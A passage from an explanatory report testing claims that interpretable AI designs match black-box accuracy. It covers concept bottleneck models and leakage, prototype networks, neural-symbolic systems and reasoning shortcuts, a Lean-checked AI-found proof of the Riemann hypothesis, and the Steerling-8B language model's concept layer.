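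On 55 data sets with yes-no outcomes, a version with smoothly declining weights was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a single TabICL model. But that version spreads its weights over too many cases to inspect. Miftachov and colleagues measure the spread by perplexity, the number of equally weighted cases that would be just as spread out. Perplexity averaged 29% of the training rows, so for a lender with 10,000 past loans, an auditor would have to look at about 2,900 records to see where one prediction came from. A version that used only the five nearest cases could be inspected by hand, but its accuracy was lower, at 81.3%.

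Eisenberg and colleagues also ran KernelICL on their four benchmark collections. Its smoothly weighted version was 0.2 to 3.0 points less accurate than TICL³, though they didn't tune its settings to each data set.

With five neighbours, an auditor can read the five records and recompute the average in seconds, but still can't see why the embedding puts those five people closest. Miftachov and colleagues looked for clues by comparing KernelICL with an ordinary nearest-neighbour method on a set of diabetes records. KernelICL's neighbours were more alike in blood glucose and body mass index, both major risk factors, and less alike in skin thickness. That is reassuring about the average patient in one data set, but it doesn't explain why the model chose a particular patient's neighbours. Similarly, a refused loan applicant would learn which past borrowers counted, but not what to change in the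 application. As with TICL³, replaying a decision requires the same stored loans.

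## Experiments with human-named concepts in image models

Trees, scorecards and GAMs need columns that each have a consistent meaning. In a loan table, a debt of 45% of income means the same thing in every row. A color photo of 224 by 224 pixels is also a row of about 150,000 numbers, but the same column may describe part of a wing in one photo and sky in the next. A GAM would draw one curve for each column, and nobody could interpret any of the curves. It would also get most photos wrong, because a wing is a pattern across many pixels. Anyone who wants a readable image model therefore has to create meaningful columns first.

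In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a neural network g to turn an image x into scores for concepts that people had named in advance, such as "black wings". A second, much simpler model f predicts the label from those scores, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The layer of scores is called a bottleneck because f gets no other information about the image.

### How a concept bottleneck works

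Suppose a model decides whether a photo shows a robin or a blackbird by scoring the photo on three concepts. Its last step is a weighted sum of those scores.

| Concept | Score | Weight for robin | Weight for blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.3 | +4 | −3 |
| Yellow beak | 0.9 | +1 | +2 |
| Black wings | 0.4 | −2 | +3 |

The robin gets 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.3 and the blackbird gets −0.9 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 2.1, so the model predicts "blackbird". A birdwatcher who compares the table with the photo may notice that the breast is red but in shadow, and change the value for "red breast" from 0.3 to 1. The totals become 4.1 for the robin and 0 for the blackbird, so the prediction changes to "robin". Nobody could make this correction in an ordinary image network, because it has no number for "red breast".

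Training requires images that people have labeled with both the concepts and the species. In joint training, a program fits both parts at once by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss

The first loss penalises wrong species predictions and the second penalises wrong concept predictions, weighted by λ. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns to predict species from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on g's concept scores.

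Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species with 112 yes-no attributes. A standard network was wrong on 17.5% of test photos, the joint bottleneck on 19.9% and the independent one on 24.0%. They also predicted the severity of arthritis from 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten features such as bone spurs. The joint bottleneck had a slightly lower error than the standard network on this task, 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two predicted features with a radiologist's readings cut the error to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues call the bottlenecks comparable to standard models. That description fits the x-ray results better than the bird results, where even the joint bottleneck made 14% more mistakes than the standard network.

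An auditor can read the last step of such a model, recompute it by hand, and compare the concept scores with the picture. But g is still a neural network, and nobody can trace how it computed the score of 0.3 for "red breast".

### Scores that carry more than their names

Joint training can adjust the concept scores in any way that helps predict the species, which probably explains part of its lead over independent training. Neither blackbirds nor starlings have a red breast, so both should get a score near 0. Suppose the network gives blackbirds 0.02 and starlings 0.12. Both scores round to "no", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the last step can still separate the two species by putting a large weight on "red breast". The explanation would then be that the bird is a starling because its breast is slightly red, which is false. Researchers call this leakage, because information passes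 through the concept layer without being part of the named concepts.

Leakage may not show up in the usual accuracy figures. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models on computer-drawn shapes, one with a λ ten times as large as the other's. Both predicted nearly every concept and label correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not reduce accuracy. The model with the larger λ lost no accuracy, but the other fell 67 percentage points below the accuracy achievable with the true concepts.

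They measure leakage for each concept with the concepts-task leakage score:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

y is the label, c is the true value of the concept and ĉ is the model's score for it. H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label, and I is how much of that uncertainty knowing c or ĉ removes. If the true answer to "red breast?" removes 5% of the uncertainty about the species and the model's score removes 12%, the CTL is 0.07. A companion measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. Across eight data sets, models with a higher CTL tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers replaced the model's scores with the true concept values, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. The CTL was close to zero for "hard" models, which train the two parts independently and round every concept to yes or no instead of passing on the unrounded scores as "soft" models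 do.

An auditor can calculate CTL only with true concept labels, and the estimate depends partly on the tool used. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, but its stability varied with the classifier used to compute it. A low CTL can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a comparison of four designs, an ordinary concept bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052, while a design called ECBM had 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. An auditor therefore has to check both that the model uses the concepts to make its prediction and that the concepts carry no extra information.

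### Accuracy after rounding the concepts

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft models with ResNet50, a standard image network. The other two data sets in the table use parts of objects as concepts.

| Data set | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
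| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concepts got about 12% of the labels right. The soft models got 71% or more right, which they can't have done from the concepts alone, so most of their accuracy on this dataset must come from leakage. Their concept accuracy was 98% or 99%, so a seller could truthfully quote high label and concept accuracy for a model whose explanations leave out most of the information it uses.

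*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will usually be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 bird concepts, a non-leaky model was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model with an extra penalty for predicting the wrong label when all the concepts were set to their true values, and it still responded well to corrections. For each species, about four of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same as in the non-leaky model.

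That is a good reason to give the leaky model to an expert who can correct it. It doesn't support a claim of full auditability, because the extra 26 points depend on 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a non-leaky model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either.

### Concepts taken from the black box

When people or a language model choose the concepts in advance, they may leave out some that the task needs. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) say that earlier models therefore often trail their black boxes significantly once researchers control for leakage. Their Mechanistic CBM takes its candidate concepts from a trained black box. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the black box's internal numbers as features,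 only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing images that activate it and images that don't, then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. A new concept layer is trained on those marks, and a linear last step predicts the label.

De Santis and colleagues limit leakage by limiting how many concepts a prediction uses, because with hundreds of scores the last step can recover hidden information by combining many small contributions. To measure this, they count how many concepts it takes, on average, to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the robin's total, the two largest contributions, 1.2 and 0.9, cover 72%, so a third is needed and the count is three. The table compares models at an average count of five and shows the better of two versions of DN-CBM.

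| Model | CUB (birds) | ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

Mechanistic CBM trails the black box by 3 to 7 points, compared with 8 to 15 for the best earlier model. On skin lesions, Mechanistic CBM still makes about a third more mistakes than the black box.

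Even these gaps may be too small, because the limit doesn't stop leakage completely. De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. The original VLG-CBM matched the black box with random words and only one or two concepts per prediction. It marks a concept as present only in images of the classes assigned to it, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class. The table therefore shows a version that marks concepts without regard to class. On the bird photos, Mechanistic CBM was clearly more accurate than random words with three to five concepts per prediction, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more.

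The count also describes only single decisions. The ImageNet model has 2,648 concepts, so an auditor can look at the five or so behind one prediction but can't read the entire model.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Many developers use a post-hoc concept bottleneck to reduce labeling work. They leave a trained network unchanged and add a thin layer that converts its internal numbers into concept scores, then a new last step that predicts the label from those scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the thin layer with random combinations of the internal numbers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

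Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has two internal numbers, a and b, and someone labels a + 2b "striped" and 3a − b "feathered". The last step can recover a as (striped + 2 × feathered) / 7 and b as (3 × striped − feathered) / 7, and then predict exactly as the black box would, whatever the labels are. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a modest number of random concepts is enough to recover the internal numbers of a real network.

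They then tested whether each score measured the concept it was named after, using drawings of shapes with known colours and textures in 36 classes. They first trained the last step, which predicts classes from concepts, in the usual way. They then replaced it with the correct rule, which works only if the concept scores are right.

| Source of the concept labels | Trained last step | Correct rule |
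|---|---|---|
| True labels, with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a model that matches images with text | 99% | 54% |
| True labels on very different images | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Random errors did little harm because they cancel out in training, but with consistent errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, the layer learns a different concept. The 4% result is probably unusually bad, since Grounding DINO was trained on natural photos and struggled with plain shapes on a white background. Still, all four models scored nearly perfectly on the measure developers usually report.

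### Captions instead of scores

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with sentences. A model that can describe images writes several captions for each photo, and a program deletes the names of classes and broader groups, such as bird families. RoBERTa, a language model, then predicts the class from the text alone. It classified 76.9% of the bird photos and 73.9% of the ImageNet photos correctly. The paper doesn't compare it with a black box on the same task, and it lists other concept models that reach 84% to 87% on the birds, so the result doesn't show that the method matches black-box accuracy.

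An auditor can read everything the first stage passes to the second and check it against the photo, which is much easier than checking hundreds of decimals. Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction. It blocks hidden signals in decimals, but the captioning model could still recognise a species and describe its typical plumage instead of the bird in the photo. Both stages are also neural networks that nobody can read. To find out which phrases mattered, the researchers rely on a post-hoc explanation, deleting phrases and measuring how much the class score falls.

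They also added a phrase typical of the correct class to each caption. On the 20 bird species the model most often got wrong, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the classifier responds to the phrases, but it doesn't show that the original captions were true.

### Matching parts of pictures

ProtoPNet, a 2019 model that Rudin helped design, learns "prototypes" instead of using named concepts. Each prototype is a patch from a training photo, such as the head of a particular cardinal. To identify the bird in a new photo, the model finds the patch most similar to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The explanation is that certain parts of the bird look like parts of birds in the training photos.

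ProtoPNet computes similarity from its internal numbers, which may not agree with what people see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to notice, and ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. It still predicted the correct species, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. In a more realistic experiment, they compressed the training photos of half the species. Similarity scores for those species dropped sharply on uncompressed photos that looked the same to people. The network had partly learned to recognise compression, and its explanations did not show this. Training against the added noise made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy.

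*HIVE* (2021) found that people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the scores of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and no significant relation to ProtoPNet's scores. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) still lists this gap between human ratings and model scores as unresolved.

### Which claims of equal accuracy survive

The best-supported claim concerns the knee x-rays. Koh and colleagues' independent model had an error of 0.435, against 0.441 for the standard network. Its last step was trained only on radiologists' readings, so it couldn't learn to use hidden signals in the scores. That step was a small neural network, but a linear model in its place was about as accurate. The task suits the method unusually well, because doctors use the same ten features to grade the disease and the list leaves out very little.

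On the birds, hard models match ResNet50 at about 73% accuracy, but that is a weak black box, since Koh and colleagues' standard network classified 82.5% of photos correctly in 2020. Koh and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network can learn to recognise the species and fill in its usual attributes. Alshami and colleagues found signs of such memorising. They changed one attribute in synthetic birds, and the hard models detected the new attribute only 31% to 34% of the time.

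The models fail to match black-box accuracy on either set of object parts once the concepts are hard. Mechanistic CBM would count as a match only if the buyer had agreed beforehand to lose 3 to 7 points. A radiologist using the knee model with a linear last step can compare all ten scores with the x-ray and recompute the grade by hand, but cannot see how the network produced the scores.

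## Experiments that combine neural networks with logic

The last step of a concept bottleneck is usually a weighted sum with weights learned in training. In a neural-symbolic system, people write that step as an explicit rule, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", but a neural network still has to detect the pedestrian or red light in the image.

Researchers combine neural networks with logic in three main ways. A logic program can work out the answer from symbols a network recognises. Training can penalise a network for breaking rules, so that it learns to follow them. A network can also propose a complete answer, such as a mathematical proof, for a separate program to accept or reject.

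### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language of the same name that uses a neural network's outputs as probabilities in a logic program. The paper's simplest task is to add the handwritten digits in two images. The network gives each image a probability for each of the ten digits, and the program's only rule is that the answer is the sum of the two digits.

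Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being a 5. It gives the second image an 80% chance of being a 4, 15% for a 2 and 5% for a 9. Two pairs of digits add up to 7:

3 and 4: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.720

5 and 2: 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015

The probability that the sum is 7 is therefore 73.5%. The other 26.5% goes to the sums 5, 9, 12 and 14.

The training data contain only the sums, not the digits. If the correct sum for this pair is 7, the program calculates how the 73.5% would change if the network gave a digit a different probability. Each extra percentage point on "the first image is a 3" adds 0.80 points to the probability of 7, while an extra point on "5" adds only 0.15. Training therefore raises the probability the network gives to 3, and over thousands of pairs the network can learn to recognise digits that nobody has labeled.

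Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that had to choose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate in the end. It also outperformed a stronger network that processed each image separately before combining them. A longer version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), attributes the advantage to DeepProbLog having to learn only ten digits, rather than the hundred pairs of digits the ordinary network had to learn. It describes the difference with 30,000 training examples as "significant, but not immense". After a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers without further training, though somewhat less accurately.

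A system with a readable rule can beat a black box, at least when people already know the exact rule, as they do for addition but not for predicting who will default on a loan. DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition, while the ordinary network had to learn it from examples.

Anyone can recompute the 73.5% by hand from the digit probabilities. But the 90% for "3" comes from a neural network and is as hard to trace as a concept score in a bottleneck model.

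### Rules as training penalties

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified driving task to describe several methods that build rules into training. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose the network estimates that a dashcam photo has a 90% chance of showing a red light and a 20% chance of showing a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the chance of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the network's estimates imply a 92% chance that the car must stop.

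The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the share that agrees with the correct action. It is −log 0.92 = 0.08 if the car should stop, and −log 0.08 = 2.53 if it should go. The training program multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual loss for wrong actions.

After training, the network predicts the action directly, without using the rule. Marconato and colleagues warn that such a network can break the rule on new photos, even if it never did so in training. Someone who reads the rule therefore learns what the developers wanted the network to do, which may differ from what it does. DeepProbLog gives a stronger guarantee, because its program never predicts an answer that the rule forbids for the symbols it received.

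Logic Tensor Networks turn rules into arithmetic on degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If "red light" is 0.9 true and "pedestrian" is 0.2 true, then "red light and pedestrian" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 true. Training rewards the network for producing symbols that make the rules as true as possible. When predicting, the system also uses the rules to choose the action that best fits the most likely symbols.

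This arithmetic only approximates logic. "Red light" and "red light and red light" mean the same thing, but if the first has a value of 0.9, multiplication gives the second a value of 0.81. Two engineers who write the same traffic law in different ways could therefore get different models.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives correct answers and obeys its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, give an example in which the training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly, but three readings of the other digits fit equally well.

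| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer for 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer for 2 + 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer for 3 + 4 (not in training) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

All three readings get every training sum right, and would also be right on new images of the same four additions. The mistake appears only with a new combination, such as 3 + 4.

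Longer training doesn't help, because according to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), a shortcut already achieves the best possible score on the training data. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) adds that the problem affects the semantic loss and methods that soften the rules, such as Logic Tensor Networks, as well as DeepProbLog.

In the driving task, a network could record every pedestrian as a red light. The car would stop at the right moments, but its explanation ("there was a red light") would often be false. This becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network, for example in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. The ambulance would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. Such a shortcut can occur even if every symbol is a plain yes or no, whereas leakage involves extra information hidden in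 the concept scores.

### Accuracy against neural networks

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks that allow shortcuts, and tests five models on three of them. The models add digits after training on pairs that are either both even or both odd, decide whether two pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, and choose safe actions in computer-drawn traffic scenes.

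The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if a model misses many cases of a class or wrongly assigns many other cases to it. "Symbols" refers to the digits, shapes or traffic objects that the model recognised.

| Model | Digits: answers | Digits: symbols | Shapes: answers | Shapes: symbols | Traffic: answers | Traffic: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
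| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Plain neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

On the digit task, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but misidentified nearly all the digits. A log of its decisions would show correct addition, but of numbers that weren't in the pictures. The concept bottleneck model recognized symbols better because Bortolotti and colleagues trained it with labels for some of them, including 100 examples in the digit task. The symbol scores for the plain network and CLIP are less reliable because they come from a post-hoc method that can add noise.

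Which kind of system is more accurate depends on the task. DeepProbLog clearly beat both neural baselines on digits. CLIP was ahead on shapes, and in traffic both baselines beat the best neural-symbolic system, scoring 0.93 and 0.90 against 0.82. The plain network's traffic scores varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.18), while CLIP's varied less. An outsider who had set a margin of 0.05 in advance would accept DeepProbLog on digits and reject both neural-symbolic systems on the other tasks. The networks in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones could raise the scores of either kind of system.

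Bortolotti and colleagues also changed the traffic rules so that vehicles could cross red lights in an emergency. The plain network's score fell from 0.93 to 0.47, while that of Logic Tensor Networks fell only from 0.82 to 0.72. This is some evidence that explicit rules help when circumstances change, but CLIP scored highest under the new rules, at 0.81.

### Finding and preventing shortcuts

Developers can check for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program that counts the readings of the symbols that would give every training example its correct label. If there is more than one, a shortcut is possible. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when three symbols are all true. Even if the training data cover every combination, there are six such readings, because the network can put the three symbols in any order. If the answer instead depends on whether an odd number of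 symbols are true, there are 24, because the network can also flip any two of them without changing the answer. With a single training example, that number rises to 192.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also searches exhaustively for unintended readings, then adds constraints until none remain. Both methods analyse only the rules and the training combinations, so an outsider could run them without access to the trained network.

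Song and Hoehndorf (2026) also changed how the systems learn. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, they add background rules, for instance that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A network that recorded pedestrians as red lights would break this rule whenever a pedestrian appeared in a photo with a green light. The rules make such readings less probable but don't forbid them, because a mistaken rule could otherwise exclude the true reading. The method improved results only where the rules settled something the labels had left open.

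Song and Hoehndorf compare their method with other neural-symbolic systems, not with a plain network. Their results are therefore about recognising symbols and can't support a claim that the method matches black-box accuracy.

Takemura and Inoue tie each network output to one symbol and report far fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods. In their digit example, however, the rules require any pair that sums to 5 to be a 2 followed by a 3. That comes close to labeling the digits, so the extra information may explain part of the improvement. Bortolotti and colleagues consider labels for the symbols the only general way to guarantee avoiding shortcuts, and people have to produce those labels.

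### A proof that computers checked in full

Mathematics avoids this problem because its symbols have exact definitions in a formal language and don't have to match anything in a photo. A network can therefore propose a proof, and a much simpler program can check every step.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Alpöge released no written version because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

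The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post in which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains how to test AI-written Lean code.

The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians think it means. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used a statement from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had carefully vetted it.

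The code also has to compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

Finally, the proof has to be valid and not exploit a fault in Lean, which had such a bug earlier in 2026. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The communities ran the checkers on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the checks.

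Outsiders repeated much of this work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proven statements) that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the same checker took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran on that version accepted it.

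Someone who trusts neither Claude nor Anthropic can run the same programs and reach the same verdict. Of the four checks an auditor may want to make, this one completely verifies the output. It doesn't show how Claude found the argument, so Claude is still a black box, but the theorem is true regardless.

### Checked but not yet understood

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs from the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The proof about ideal fluids had a human-readable write-up. The one about ordinary fluids had a rougher paper with a clear general strategy. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof ranked last because it existed only as Lean code.

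Rubinstein has started a guide to it with the help of several AI systems. The November 22 draft has 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The checkers had accepted every step by then, but mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere need to know why the steps work. The Lean and Mathlib communities also expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the new ideas.

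A readable proof isn't necessarily correct, either. Torres reports that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft, written without AI, in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Even when a result comes with both a readable paper and checked code, the two may not match. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates on Xena that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem can still be true, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But people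 who read the paper see a different argument from the one that was checked, much as people who read a post-hoc explanation of a loan model see something other than the model's own calculation.

### Why most decisions about people have no such checker

A proof checker needs an exact statement of what would make an answer correct, which exists for the Riemann hypothesis but not for "this person should get a loan." Whether an applicant will default depends on events over the next few years, which nobody can deduce from an application form. People also disagree about what would make a refusal fair, so any formal definition would leave out part of the dispute.

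Writing an exact statement is hard even in mathematics. The theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state formally. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most intricate definitions.

A checker can still settle narrower questions about a loan, such as whether the lender applied its published rule or whether a higher income can ever lower an applicant's score in a particular model. But it has to take the recorded facts as given, so if a network misreads a payslip, the checker will approve a wrong decision that follows correctly from the misread income. Marconato and colleagues raise the same problem for cars. Engineers might prove that a vehicle always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on, but that proof doesn't protect a person who steps into the road if the symbol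 stays off.

### Products sold as auditable

A company that sells "auditable neural-symbolic AI" could be using any of these designs. Suppose its network reads an applicant's bank statements and can record two symbols, "unstable income" and "high debt", and a rule refuses anyone with either. If the company trained the network only on past refusals, the network could record high debt as unstable income, just as the driving network recorded pedestrians as red lights. Every decision would follow the rule and the log would be complete, but an applicant with too much debt would get the wrong reason for the refusal and might look for a steadier job instead of paying off a loan.

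An independent tester could catch this error by having people label both symbols on a sample of bank statements and comparing their labels with the network's. The tester couldn't find the error from the company's own log, because it contains only the symbols the network produced. The tester would also need to know whether the rule determines the final decision or was only used as a penalty in training.

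## Experiments with language models built to be interpretable

A proof checker can approve a proof without anyone understanding the language model that wrote it. Most of what language models write, such as a letter explaining why a bank refused a loan, has no such checker, so an auditor who wants to know where the words came from has to look inside the model. In February 2026, the AI company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model built to allow this kind of inspection. It has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how the company built it and conclude that a model can be both interpretable and competitive.

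### A sum before every word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, the model's layers produce a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Steerling) that summarises that position and its context. To score each token in its vocabulary, the model multiplies the hidden state, number by number, with a list stored for that token and adds up the products. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear.

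Steerling adds a concept layer just before that step. It splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of named concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, called its direction, and its weight depends on how active the concept is at that position. The second part, u, is a similar sum of concepts that the model discovered in training and that nobody named in advance. The remainder, ε, is whatever the two sums leave out. If W is the stored list for a token, the token's score is

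k·W + u·W + ε·W

Multiplying the parts separately and adding the results gives the same total as multiplying the whole, so each concept's share of the score is exact. For example, if the model is writing to a loan applicant and the next word is either "declined" or "approved", a reader can calculate how much each concept adds to the score of each word.

| Part | "declined" | "approved" |
|---|---|---|
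| Consumer lending | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| Financial risk | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Formal tone | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Discovered concepts | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| Remainder | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Score | 6.2 | 4.6 |

A lead of 1.6 makes "declined" about five times as likely as "approved". Named concepts account for 0.6 of that lead, discovered concepts for 0.8 and the remainder for 0.2. Consumer lending is the named concept that contributes most to "declined", but it adds almost as much to "approved", so it had little effect on the choice. An auditor needs to compare the two columns to see this.

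Exactness alone is a weak guarantee because ε is whatever is left over, so the three parts add up to h no matter how badly the concepts fit. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state this way using useless concepts, and nearly all of it would end up in ε. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the share of each score that comes from concepts, ignoring signs. For "declined" this is (3.1 + 2.4) / 6.2, or 89%. Steerling's average share was 88% before the company trained it to follow instructions and 89% afterwards.

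That measure counts both named and discovered concepts, and Steerling has 33,732 named and 101,196 discovered. In the example, the measure is 89%, but named concepts supply only half of the score. To keep the list short, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token.

The remainder is also hard to remove without losing accuracy. Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without it from the start, so that every score came entirely from concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over guessing. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. These results are compatible because the company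 had randomly switched off the remainder during training, which trains a model to work without it. But the finished model could still use its discovered concepts.

The concept layer sits on top of 32 ordinary neural network layers and, at this size, makes up only about 4% of the parameters. The table for "declined" shows that "financial risk" was active but not whether the applicant's debt or their address activated it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model.

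### A library of 33,732 names

Training the named concepts required a large amount of labeled text, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce the labels with other AI models. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with words or phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped the incoherent ones, and a language model named the rest. The program then merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 topics. The company added short lists of labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to AI safety. A smaller model then labeled the full training text, about 11 billion passages.

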